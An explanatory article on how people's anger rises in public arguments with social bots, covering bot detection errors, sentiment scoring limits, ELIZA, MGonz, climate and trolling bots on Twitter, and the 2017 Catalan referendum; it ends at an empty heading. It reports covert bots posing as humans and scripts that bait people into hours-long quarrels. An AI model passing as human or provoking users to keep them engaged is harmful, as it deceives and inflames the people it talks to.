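# Emotional escalation in public arguments between people and social bots

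## What social bots are and how anger in an argument is measured

A social bot is a social media account, run wholly or partly by software, that posts to people or interacts with them. Some bots pass on disaster warnings or moderate forums. Others join political arguments, and people answer them, often without knowing that nobody is reading their replies. Researchers have studied these exchanges since the 2010s, mostly on Twitter (now X) and Reddit. They want to know why people keep arguing with a bot, whether it makes them angrier and whether the anger lasts. To find out, they usually have to identify which accounts are bots and judge how hostile a text is, and both steps are prone to known errors.

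### Kinds of bot

The definition above depends only on automation. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same criterion because it is objective, whereas a bot's intent or its likeness to a human is a matter of opinion. Many researchers use the term more narrowly. *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics* (Ng and Carley) collects eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, several of which require the account to imitate a human or serve a malicious purpose. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether an account is a bot or a person. An account that uses an app to copy its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter is partly automated, though hardly anyone would call the owner a bot.

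The simplest bots that take part in arguments are fixed scripts. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the bot, writes some messages and a rule for sending them, such as whenever a post contains a certain phrase. Many scripts send stateless replies, which depend only on the message just before them. The program keeps no record of the earlier conversation, so it may send the same sentence three times in a row.

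Other accounts write almost nothing and mostly repost. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) describes one that reposted tweets with the hashtag #GreenEnergy to about a thousand followers. An account like this cannot take part in an argument, but it can spread a provocative post to people who will argue about it.

An astroturf bot is a political bot that poses as an ordinary supporter to make a cause look popular. The name describes what the account is for more than how it works, since the operator can run it on a script, on reposts or on a language model. One invented supporter has little effect, so operators run many accounts together. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Bots* that coordinated accounts in general may each look normal on their own.

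In a language-model agent, the text comes from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of writing to produce plausible continuations. Sometimes the model also chooses what the account does next. Such an agent can take up what a person has actually written, which a script cannot. Early versions were more of a hobby than a threat: Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, describe bots built on the model GPT-2 that chatted in special Reddit forums around the turn of 2021. Language models have since cut the cost of a convincing human-sounding account to near zero, according to Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*

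Any of these bots may be covert or disclosed. A covert bot passes as a human user, while a disclosed bot has a profile or messages that identify it as automated. Disclosed bots are the easiest to study. Reddit has a long tradition of them, and users there reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to rate them. Sun and colleagues used those votes to list 3,389 bots and sorted them into 18 types, including moderators, joke-tellers and bots that post about politics. An account needed at least ten votes to be listed, and a covert bot that users expose may disappear before it collects ten. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they undercount covert, malevolent bots for this reason.

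### Three things called escalation

Researchers and journalists use "escalation" to mean at least three things. In the strict sense, it is a rise in hostility from one message to the next within an exchange. It can also mean a change in the tone of a person's posts after the exchange has ended, which is called carry-over. A third meaning is a rise in the average hostility of messages on a topic.

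An invented thread shows how much these can differ. A town plans to close a shopping street to cars, and Marta, who keeps a shop there, argues with a covert bot that runs on a fixed script. The table lists the hostility rating, from 0 to 1, that a careful reader might give each message. It also lists a sentiment score, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely readers are to find the message rude or abusive.

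| Message | Writer | What the message does | Reader's rating | Sentiment score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot | Asserts that the closure will harm no shop | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Marta | Reports that two shops on another closed street went bankrupt and their staff lost their jobs | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Bot | Repeats message 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Marta | Asks for an answer, and complains that a stranger has just called her a moron | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
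| 5 | Bot | Repeats message 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Marta | Thanks the account, with heavy sarcasm, for its brilliant and helpful contribution | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The reader's ratings of Marta rise from 0.1 to 0.7, so there is escalation, all of it on her side. If her posts average 0.15 in both the week before the quarrel and the week after, there is no carry-over. Suppose the thread also belongs to a debate of 1,000 messages, and the other 994 average 0.2000. Her six-message quarrel raises the overall average to 0.2001, a change nobody would detect.

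A person can also show carry-over without escalation, for example by staying at 0.1 throughout a thread and then posting at 0.25 for the rest of the week. And if an operator adds 100 astroturf messages rated 0.8 to the same debate, its average rises from 0.20 to about 0.25, even though no human has become angrier. A finding that bots made a debate more hostile therefore does not establish whether they affected any of the people in it.

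### Scoring hostility in text

Nobody can rate millions of messages by hand, so researchers use software. The simplest sentiment scorers use a list of words, each with a value ("awful" low, "lovely" high), and combine the values of the words they find. Others learn from examples that people have labelled. Emotion word lists work similarly to the simplest scorers but use finer categories. Ng and Carley used software that counts the words in each tweet in categories such as abusive terms, expletives and negative sentiment. *Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* applied a word list to 691,234 tweets by American politicians, television journalists and activists to test whether moral vocabulary in a tweet was associated with hate speech in the roughly 35.5 million replies.

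Toxicity scores come from classifiers trained on human judgements of whole comments. Perspective, a widely used one, was trained on Wikipedia discussion-page comments that paid raters had labelled.

All of these tools would work poorly on Marta's thread. Her report of the bankruptcies gets a very negative score because it is bad news, though it expresses no anger at anyone. The toxicity score peaks at message 4 because she quotes an insult someone else threw at her. Her most hostile message is sarcastic, so a scorer that counts "brilliant" and "helpful" rates it the friendliest. A researcher who plotted her sentiment scores would see −0.7, −0.5 and 0.8 (invented numbers) and conclude that the bot had cheered her up. A good modern language model would catch some of these mistakes, but each one comes from scoring words or single messages without their context.

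Negative sentiment is a poor proxy for anger. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built a classifier for moral outrage. They define outrage as feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived violation of the writer's morals, together with a wish to blame or punish. They trained the classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets from public scandals, then ran an ordinary negative-sentiment classifier over the same tweets. The rank correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. A study that finds more negative sentiment after contact with bots therefore does not by itself show more outrage.

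The check on toxicity scores is rougher. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) used Perspective to find Wikipedia discussions that began politely and then turned toxic, and asked three people to read each one in full. All three agreed in only 14% of cases that the last comment was a personal attack on someone in the conversation. The other 86% were not necessarily errors, because unanimity is a strict test and a comment can be rude without attacking a participant. But the result shows that discussions selected by toxicity score need a lot of further checking before they can be counted as fights.

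Even a perfect reading of a post measures only the anger its writer expresses, which may differ from the anger the writer feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted, then showed the posts to other people, who consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported. Human ratings, which most classifiers learn from, may well be exaggerated in the same way. The alternative is to ask people directly, as *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging, and outrage* did by adding up how angry, disgusted and repulsed participants said they were. Their outrage was 0.19 standard deviations higher when they had been using Twitter. Self-reports avoid the problem of sarcasm, but researchers can collect them only from people who agree to take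 part, and seldom during an argument.

### How arguments between people turn hostile

Arguments between people turn hostile even without bots, so claims about bots need human arguments as a baseline. The same Wikipedia study gives the best detailed account of how people turn hostile. Zhang and colleagues took 635 discussions that began civilly and ended with one of the first two speakers attacking someone, and paired each with a discussion on the same page that stayed civil. The pairing removes the effect of topic, leaving differences in how people talked.

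The first two comments often differed between discussions that later turned nasty and those that stayed civil. The nasty ones more often opened with a direct question or a sentence that began with "you", while the civil ones more often opened with thanks, a greeting or a hedge such as "it seems". In the first reply, "you" was associated with later attacks, and starting with "I" or "we" was associated with discussions that stayed civil. When the eventual attacker commented first, the other person also used "you" unusually often. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the replier pushing back and perhaps escalating the conflict, which would mean that both people contributed to the attack.

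These signals are weak, however. Given two conversation openings, a model using these signals picked the one that would end in an attack 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human readers were right 72% of the time. Some conversations that seemed likely to end in an attack recovered because a participant kept calm or apologised. The study is also correlational, so it cannot show whether a blunt question provokes anger or reveals that someone is already annoyed. An experiment could separate the two, and a bot with fixed wording would be convenient for running one.

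Wikipedia editors work on a shared task, while Twitter users post to an audience that can reward them with likes and shares. Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, comparing the likes and shares each person's outrage received one day with the amount of outrage that person posted the next. Twice the usual feedback was associated with 2–3% more outrage the following day, after adjusting for how much people tweeted and for feedback on their other posts. Two experiments with 240 participants on a simulated Twitter gave similar results. Among politically engaged users, feedback had a smaller effect on plain negative sentiment than on outrage, and among other users it had no effect on plain negative sentiment.

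An increase of 2–3% is small, and it was smaller for users with a long history of posting, as one would expect of people who have already learned which posts get likes. Feedback also mattered less in politically extreme networks, where outrage is common and users seemed to follow local norms. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* found in four large datasets that people's posting in general, not just their outrage, fits models first built to explain how animals learn from rewards.

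Whether anger earns more likes depends on who is posting. On the government accounts in *Going rogue*, angry tweets gained more likes and retweets than tweets in any other mood. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that the more negative a tweet about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, the more people shared it, though the effect per tweet was slight. But *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures than for ordinary users* (Schöne, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) reports that famous accounts gain more from negativity, so a private person who loses her temper with a bot may get few likes for it. The audience can also influence her more directly, because people want to punish an act more when they see others condemning it (*Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*).

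### Bot scores and their errors

To compare arguments with bots to arguments between people, researchers have to know which accounts are bots. Ordinary users are poor at spotting covert bots, so most studies of Twitter have relied on a bot score, a classifier's estimate of how likely an account is to be automated. These scores usually come from Botometer, a free service from Indiana University.

Yang and colleagues, who include its makers, explain how it works. Botometer collects an account's profile, recent posts, timing and contacts and turns them into more than 1,000 numerical features. These go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees, each of which runs through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes "bot" or "human". In the early versions the score was simply the share of trees that voted "bot". Users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance that the account was automated,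 which is a different thing. Later versions rescale the score and add a second figure based on Bayes' rule:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, which Botometer's third version set at 15%. If only 3% of the accounts in a debate are bots, the estimated probability that an account is a bot will be too high.

The decision trees can only detect bots similar to those in their training data. When Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of known bots and tested them on another, accuracy often fell sharply, in some cases to worse than a coin toss. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), bot-detection benchmarks overstate performance because they split accounts at random into training and test sets. Bots from one operator resemble each other, so a random split puts very similar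 bots in both sets.

The classifier's features include the sentiment of an account's posts, which creates another problem for research on anger. If the classifier flags some accounts partly because of their emotional language, a finding that flagged accounts use more emotional language may just reflect how the classifier selects them.

When bots are rare, humans can make up a large share of the accounts that even an accurate classifier flags. If 10% of 10,000 accounts are bots, a classifier that catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans will flag 900 bots and 450 humans, so a third of the flagged accounts will be human. If only 1% of the accounts were bots, the same classifier would flag 90 bots and 495 humans, and about 85% of the flagged accounts would be human.

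A simple count of flagged accounts gives 13.5% bots in the first case, when the true share is 10%. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates: (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. This works only if the error rates hold for the accounts being studied, and the published dispute over Botometer is largely about whether anyone knows those rates.

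In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested bot detection on accounts whose nature was mostly beyond doubt, such as those of members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019 and reweighted the sample so that 15% were bots. With a strict cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German elections had used, 41% of the flagged accounts were people and about 80% of the bots were missed. More than a quarter of the self-declared bots in their main list crossed the cut-off at least once, so their classification changed between bot and human during the study.

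In April 2018, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer, at the common cut-off of 0.5, flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because those accounts had been added to the training data. They also manually checked accounts that Botometer had flagged in real debates. Among 109 followers of German political parties, they found no bots, and over a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet. Among 121 accounts that a published study had counted as vaccine bots, they judged 116 to be people with no sign of automation, many of them doctors and health researchers. The other five were harmless automated feeds. They concluded that the whole field was "fundamentally flawed" and that they had yet to see one credible malicious social bot.

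In their reply, Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil kept changing what counted as a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil classed automatic news feeds and accounts that cross-post through apps as human, although Botometer's definition covers partial automation, and they also treated suspended accounts as human. Cresci and colleagues further object that the pair's rerun of the German study used a different model and a different set of accounts, of which the pair inspected 0.04%. They add that politicians' accounts, which teams often run with scheduling software, are a poor sample of Twitter.

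These objections refute the claim that there are no social bots, but they do much less to defend the published counts. A pediatric nurse who tweets under her own name is a false positive on any definition, and Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams who checked flagged accounts themselves and found one automated account among 97. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's narrower conclusion is sounder. They concluded that a bot score is weak evidence of how many accounts are bots unless someone also checks those accounts by hand. Cresci and colleagues recommend such checks too.

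*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* counted every account with a score above its cut-off as a bot, and cited 0.5 as the most common cut-off. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) used the same method and defended its result by running a second tool on 2,661 accounts. One tool flagged 25% of them and the other 27%, but similar percentages don't show that the tools agreed, since they could have flagged entirely different accounts. The choice of cut-off can also change the reported share of bots. In 2022, Musk's lawyers used the bot-detection tool Botometer to argue that 33% of visible Twitter accounts were false or spam. Its maintainer, Kaicheng Yang, replied that the number "doesn't mean anything" without the threshold, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

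Botometer can no longer be used to check whether a current account is a bot. The service stopped after Twitter tightened access to its data in 2023, and Elmas notes that the version that returned in September 2024 gives only past scores. Its data ended before the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 appeared. Researchers who run their own bots avoid the problem because they know which accounts are bots. Those who study existing debates, such as the ones over the Catalan independence referendum or climate change, have to infer which accounts are bots, and may mistake some angry people for bots.

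## How a simple script can keep a person arguing for hours

Programs could keep up one side of a quarrel decades before Twitter existed. Many of them descend from ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist who answers a patient's statements with questions. It searches each typed sentence for a known pattern and rearranges the words. In an example from University of Miami teaching notes, if someone types "You are" followed by some words, the program returns "So, I'm", the same words, and "am I?" When no pattern fits, it uses a stock phrase such as "Tell me more."

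A program based on Weizenbaum's ELIZA once infuriated an executive, though ELIZA was not designed to annoy anyone. Daniel Bobrow, who headed artificial intelligence research at the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, tells the story in *A Turing Test Passed*. One Saturday morning in the 1960s, a vice president of the firm wanted the computer for a sales demonstration. He found a teletype with a note telling him to type his messages and end each one with a full stop. He assumed it connected him to Bobrow at home, but he was typing to the program. He asked to use the computer and got back a question about why he wanted to know. He explained that he might make some extra sales and was asked why he wasn't sure. Eventually he typed that Bobrow must phone him, but he left out the full stop, so the program sent no reply. Furious, he rang Bobrow, woke him up and asked why he was being so "snotty". Bobrow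 replied much as the program had, by asking what he meant by that.

This funny story comes from one of the people in it, so the details may have been embellished over the years. The Miami notes also include a version in which the sleeper is Weizenbaum and the call comes at four in the morning. But the misunderstanding is easy to follow, because the vice president thought a colleague was there, and it is rude for a colleague to answer every request with a question.

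The sociologist Harold Garfinkel experimented with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář et al., 2023) reconstructs from his unpublished papers his explanation of why people read so much into the program's replies. In ordinary conversation, people assume that the other person is competent and that each reply responds to what came before. If a reply is odd, they look for an interpretation that makes sense of it or ask for clarification. ELIZA does none of this work, so the person does extra, and Garfinkel thought the effort drew people further in. In his earlier experiments, people who received random yes-or-no answers were often more satisfied with the conversation. After several failed attempts at clarification, though, people may conclude that the other party is incompetent. The vice president concluded instead that the other party was being unpleasant, which gave him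 a reason to carry on.

### MGonz and the stranger from Iowa

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, an undergraduate at University College Dublin, wrote a version of ELIZA that replaced much of the sympathy with insults. In February 1989 he put it on BITNET, a network that connected universities, and named it MGonz. BITNET users could log out and leave a program running to answer their messages, usually with something like "Back in 2 hours". Humphrys made his answering program call MGonz instead (Humphrys, 2008, *How my program passed the Turing Test*).

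For each incoming message, the answering program removed awkward characters, cut the message to 50 characters and passed it to MGonz. MGonz looked for a word or phrase that matched one of its rules, picked a canned reply, and sometimes copied part of the message into it. The answering program then sent the reply back. The replies didn't take earlier messages into account.

| What the message contained | What MGonz returned | How a person might take it |
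|---|---|---|
| "ok" at the start | "what do you mean ok its not ok at all" | A refusal to accept what they had just said |
| "yes" at the start | "i dont believe it" | An accusation of lying |
| "You are" and a description | One of seven replies, such as "i am glad i am" and the description | Defiance |
| "new" | "paris is a beautiful city" | A change of subject |
| No useful cue | "ah type something interesting or shut up" | Contempt |

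On 2 May 1989, someone at Drake University in Iowa sent Humphrys a message while he was logged out. Humphrys never found out who it was. The stranger stayed for an hour and a half and, by Humphrys's account, grew steadily more defensive and furious.

He started by complaining that he kept getting the same messages, and MGonz repeatedly replied "what are you talking about". He then suggested that two people might be using the account, or that Humphrys might have his "silly sayings" on some sort of control. He even wrote, "you sound like a goddamn robot that repeats everything." He had almost worked out that he was talking to a program, but he kept arguing.

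Accidental keyword matches helped to keep him arguing. When he asked whether there were two people on the account, the word "there" matched a list of sexual terms and triggered a question about when he had last had sex. He said yesterday. When the question came up again later, he admitted that it had been longer, but he began with "ok", which triggered the reply that it was not ok at all, so he seemed to gain nothing by backing down. Later he challenged his opponent to type something new. The word "new" was on a list of holiday words, so MGonz returned its line about Paris, and he remarked that "he said something different". He then swore at the account in a sentence starting with "you are", which triggered a reply that happened to fit perfectly, denying the description and calling him insulting. MGonz also had several lines that openly referred to itself as a computer, but none came up.

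The exchange ended when the stranger stopped typing. MGonz replied to every message sent to the account, so neither he nor anyone else could have the last word. In December 1989, the university's computer operator asked Humphrys to log off so that staff could make a backup, and MGonz replied with an insult.

Humphrys could have written some of the messages in the log himself, since he was able to send messages through the account from another computer and once did so to confuse a friend. He presents the Drake conversation as the program's work alone, and the constant repetition makes that easy to believe.

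Humphrys attributes much of the effect to surprise. Nobody on BITNET expected a program to answer a personal message. His friends, most of whom knew about MGonz, played with it briefly and got bored. One broke off to compliment him on the program. When a version went on the web in 1998, one visitor typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" three times to see what would happen. Some later visitors took offence even though they knew it was a program, and one called it a rude robot, but their conversations were short. These comparisons are imperfect because friends and curious web users differ from an unsuspecting stranger in more than knowing that MGonz is a program. Later experiments with people who know they are talking to a machine are a better test.

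Surprise alone didn't keep people arguing, either. In March and April 1989, several friends and strangers reached MGonz without warning and backed off immediately, so Humphrys had to wait for someone who would keep talking to it.

### From private messages to Twitter

Humphrys thought the conversation with the stranger also depended on privacy, because people control themselves more in front of others. That may be true of confessions about sex, but two Twitter bots later kept people arguing in public without needing to insult them.

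Nigel Leck, a software developer in Australia, built @AI_AGW because he was tired of giving climate sceptics the same answers. In Electronic Book Review's *Climate Bot Panegyric* (2019), he explains that he started from a website that listed one or two hundred common sceptical arguments with a rebuttal to each. By 2010 the program was searching Twitter every five minutes for phrases typical of these arguments, then picking a reply from a store of hundreds, according to Gizmodo's *Programmer Develops Twitter Bot to Troll Climate Change Deniers*. In an example from GOOD's *Twitter chatbot debunks climate change skeptics without tiring*, someone tweeted that warming and cooling were a natural cycle, and the bot replied, with a reference, that ancient cycles were irrelevant to the cause of recent warming.

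If the person answered, the program looked for a match in the answer and sent another rebuttal. *Bot debates Climate Denials* (KDnuggets, 2010) reports that this could go on for dozens of tweets, and *Chatbot takes on critics of climate change* (Moe, 2010) describes arguments that lasted for days. Leck's favourite opponent was Christopher Monckton, a British viscount and well-known climate sceptic, whose standard arguments the program already stored. Leck recalls that Monckton kept arguing for half the night and probably never realised he was arguing with a program.

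Sarah Nyberg's 2016 bot, @arguetron, was even simpler. It posted a progressive opinion every ten minutes and replied to anyone who responded. Sophos' *Twitter bot baits bullies into meaningless and futile arguments* (2016) explains that a few replies depended on particular words, but most were generic. That's Nonsense's *Meet Liz* quotes some of them, including "prove it to me" and "nope. wrong. wrong. wrong." One user argued with it for almost ten hours without realizing it was a bot, according to Engadget's *Sarah Nyberg's Twitter bot feeds the emptiness of alt-right trolls*.

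@AI_AGW wrote to people who had not addressed it, some of whom were not arguing at all. Moe notes that it could not recognise sarcasm. Leck reduced such errors by working out which side people were on and blocking bad matches. @arguetron, by contrast, never contacted anyone first. It had few followers, so Gizmodo's *These Bigots Have No Idea They're Arguing With a Bot* infers that most of its opponents had been searching Twitter for someone to attack. Its ten-hour argument is therefore good evidence about people who look for fights, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

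Their profiles also gave different clues. @AI_AGW had "AI" in its handle and the red eye of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, in its picture. Its display name was originally "Turing Test", after the test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Leck dropped that name because it made the bot too easy to identify, and he says he wanted that to be very hard. @arguetron used the name "Liz". Some users recognised it as a bot anyway and tried to trip it up for fun.

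Hathaway claims in *This Twitter bot tricks angry trolls into arguing with it for hours* that a female name made angry men keener to argue, but offers only examples. Two bots by Nora Reed, whose work inspired Nyberg, allow a rough comparison. One appeared to be a woman and the other a man, and both posted bland liberal opinions and answered critics with one of 18 canned replies. According to a 2016 column in Jewish World Review, people sent the female bot sexual insults and told it to go back to the kitchen, while one user diagnosed the male bot with neurosis. The column gives no counts for either bot, so we can't tell which drew more arguments.

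Publicity changed the audiences of both quarrelling bots. Grist reports that once people knew about @AI_AGW, many tested it for amusement. The same happened to @arguetron, and Sophos adds that some of the people it had fooled turned on Nyberg herself. Humphrys's account of surprise would predict this change, though news coverage also brings in people who were never looking for an argument.

Willison (2026) complains of AI bots on Twitter that answer posts with banal commentary, often adding a question to keep the person talking. Software that generates such generic replies is now a product, known as "reply guy tools".

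### Is argument stateless?

The writer Brian Christian drew a general lesson from MGonz. In *Mind vs. Machine*, he argues that verbal abuse is simpler than other conversation because argument itself is "stateless", even between people. He compares it to a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the present one:

P(next message | all earlier messages) = P(next message | last message)

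If this is right, a program without memory has no disadvantage in an argument. That is clearly true in some exchanges, since a bot can answer an insult with just another insult, and "prove it to me" fits almost any assertion. Nyberg found that nearly the same replies worked whether people were angry about feminism, Julian Assange or Donald Trump.

The climate bot worked for a slightly different reason. Its replies had real content, but the arguments it answered were so familiar that each could have a prepared rebuttal. The rebuttal to "it's a natural cycle" is the same whether the claim comes first or tenth in a conversation.

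But Christian's formula describes only one side of the MGonz exchange. The program had no memory, but the man from Drake quoted earlier messages back, complained that he had already answered a question, and insisted that they had "already decided" a point. Much of his anger probably came from this mismatch. A person who has explained something three times expects the replies to take the explanation into account, which a stateless program can't do. Two programs without memory could trade insults indefinitely with nothing to make the exchange escalate.

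The claim also fails for arguments in which people are trying to settle something. Marta, the invented shopkeeper, reported that two shops on another closed street had gone bankrupt. If someone objects that those shops were failing anyway, and she replies, "No, both made a profit until March," her opponent needs the earlier messages to know which shops she means, what happened in March and why their profits matter.

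Concessions have the same problem. If Marta accepts that deliveries will still get through, the argument can move on only if both sides treat the point as settled, but a bot with no memory may raise it again in the next message. The Next Web's *'Arguetron' is a bot with a simple mission* (2016) notes that @arguetron often fought even with people who were on its side. Clarifying doesn't help either, because "that's not what I meant" is useless to a program that no longer has the original sentence.

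Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, argued that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. Matching keywords may be enough to hurt someone or defend a fixed position, but changing someone's mind usually takes more. In experiments described in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), an AI chatbot made more than a quarter of people feel uncertain about a conspiracy theory they believed, in conversations that averaged less than eight and a half minutes. The comparison with @arguetron's ten hours is rough, since these people were in a study rather than a public argument, but the length of an argument is clearly a bad measure of how much is happening in it. Newer language-model agents with memory can follow a conversation and research their opponent, so they don't need arguments in which context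 doesn't matter.

### Why a few quarrels last so long

Arguments between people usually end because somebody gives up. HiLobrow's *Debate 2.0*, an essay about @AI_AGW, observes that the person who keeps repeating himself wins because a more reasonable opponent gets tired. A program doesn't get tired, so only the human can end the exchange.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person in an argument has a 10% chance of giving up whenever it is their turn to write. Two such people will exchange nine messages on average. If a bot that always replies takes the place of one of them, the average rises to 18, which is still a short argument.

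A stubborn person might have only a 1% chance of giving up at each turn. If this person starts an argument with an ordinary opponent, it will average about 17 messages, because the opponent soon leaves. Against the bot, it will average 198. The bot's persistence therefore makes the most difference to stubborn people, who would otherwise rely on their opponents to end the argument. The model is crude because it assumes that the chance of giving up never changes, while someone who is getting angrier might become more or less likely to quit.

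The famous cases are the ones that somebody found funny enough to save, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many people walked away from these bots. Grist reports that @AI_AGW had sent almost 40,000 tweets, but gives no count of how many started an argument. Leck once had a record of the bot's engagements, but told his interviewer that it was "long gone".

The telephone bot Lenny shows how misleading such a collection can be. It plays recordings of an elderly man to waste the time of telemarketers and scammers. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, transcribed 200 of the 487 publicly available calls and found that the caller clearly recognised Lenny as a bot in only 5% of the recordings. The published calls averaged 10 minutes and 13 seconds and 58 turns, according to *Using chatbots against voicespam*, a summary of the research. In one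 call that Kaspersky describes, a woman talked for more than 40 minutes before she began to suspect a recording, and then continued for a while, much as the man from Drake had done.

Only 1 to 2% of calls to Lenny last longer than ten minutes, according to Vice's *The story of Lenny, the internet's favorite telemarketing troll*. Some of the short calls have no person on the line, so this doesn't mean that 98% of callers saw through the trick. Telemarketers also have a financial reason to keep talking, which people arguing on Twitter usually don't. Hearing only the published recordings would make a ten-minute call seem normal, and the stories about MGonz and @arguetron probably also exaggerate how often people get stuck.

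## How bots reach people in a heated debate

@AI_AGW and @arguetron argued with people by replying to them. In the large political debates that researchers have measured, bots mostly reposted what other accounts had written. Many studies count these reposts as contact between a bot and a person, so bots that reportedly interacted with thousands of people may have had very few arguments.

### Replies, mentions, reposts and hashtags

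Suppose Marta, the invented shopkeeper, tweets about the two bankrupt shops and adds the hashtag #HighStreet. A bot can reply to her, and its message then appears under hers. It can also mention her by putting her username in its own post. Twitter notifies her in both cases. If the bot reposts her tweet, its followers see her words under her name. If it posts under #HighStreet without addressing anyone, people who search for the hashtag may find it. Most of @arguetron's opponents probably found that bot this way.

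When a bot replies to a user or mentions them, the user sees new text that may make them angry. A repost of the user's own tweet gives them little to object to, though it may show the tweet to strangers who then attack them.

Some bots do almost nothing except repost. *Brexit and bots* (2021) examined the bots active on 11 December 2019, the day before the British general election. Those that had joined the debate since 6 December usually made a single repost, while longer-established bots behaved in more varied ways. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) cites a network of 13,493 accounts that reposted partisan news in bulk during the Brexit campaign and disappeared shortly after the referendum. In Italy, *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) found groups of bots that each reposted several prominent accounts from the same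 political camp. The largest group was on the right.

People who already take sides probably meet more bots than others do. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers ran test accounts with no built-in political preferences, starting them at different points on the American political spectrum. The accounts that started on the left or right ended up following more bot-like accounts than those that started in the centre.

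### The Catalan referendum of 2017

Catalonia held a referendum on independence from Spain on 1 October 2017 as an act of civil disobedience, and police used violence against demonstrators. For *Bots sustain and inflate striking opposition in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) followed the debate on Twitter from 22 September to 3 October. They collected every tweet they could find with search terms such as #Catalonia, #1Oct and #votarem ("we will vote"). A journal published the study later that year as *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*.

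The size of the dataset is uncertain. The abstract gives nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users, but the methods section gives about 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 users. Both versions of the article contain this mismatch. The figures in the methods section are more specific and probably more accurate.

Botometer was too slow for so many accounts because Twitter limited how much data it could request. Stella and colleagues instead trained a logistic regression, a formula that here added up ten weighted features of an account's metadata to classify it as a bot or a human. In tests on known bots and humans, it correctly labelled 99% of the bots and 88% of the humans. In the Catalan debate, it labelled nearly one user in three a bot. If it was equally accurate there, it mislabelled 12% of the humans, so the true share of bots was closer to a quarter, and more than a quarter of the accounts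 labelled as bots belonged to people.

The researchers measured tone with software that scores text in several languages, with 0 as neutral. Human coders also read 2,413 tweets and found the same trend over time. But a negative score doesn't necessarily indicate anger. A tweet about injured demonstrators and a protest against the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, scored −0.431, but it may just have been reporting bad news, like Marta's report of the bankruptcies.

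Bots produced 23.6% of all posts and similar shares of reposts (22.1%) and mentions (23.8%), but 38.8% of replies. Stella and colleagues infer that the bots preferred this more targeted form of contact.

Bots rarely replied to people during the referendum. Interactions from bots to people made up 19% of the total. Of these, 74% were reposts and 25% were mentions, which leaves about 1% for replies, or about one in 500 of all interactions. Bots wrote a large share of the replies mainly because there were so few replies, so that share does not show that they spent much of the referendum arguing with people.

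To see which people the bots contacted, Stella and colleagues narrowed the data to strong ties. They kept a link only if one account had reposted another and had also replied to it or mentioned it. This left about 12,000 accounts and 16,000 links. They then split the accounts into two groups, with as few links as possible between them. The method starts from a matrix:

L = D − A

A matrix records which accounts are linked and how many links each account has. One of its eigenvectors, the Fiedler vector, gives every account a positive or negative number, and the sign determines the account's group. Each of the two groups had about 6,300 accounts. Hashtags showed that one group supported independence, and 18% of its accounts were bots, compared with 12% in the other group.

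People in this network were on average 1.8 times more central than bots, as measured by PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would land on a given account. Bots were mostly on the edge of the network, but their links led towards its best-connected people. People who received more contact from other people also tended to receive more from bots (Kendall's tau was about 0.62). If we ignore ties, this means that in about 81% of pairs of people, the one who heard more from humans also heard more from bots.

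The correlation vanished when Stella and colleagues shuffled the links at random, and they describe the pattern as strategic targeting. The shuffling rules out coincidence, but it can't show that an operator chose the targets. A bot that reposts whatever is popular under #1Oct will mostly repost well-known people, because other users repost them too.

### Did the bots make the conflict worse?

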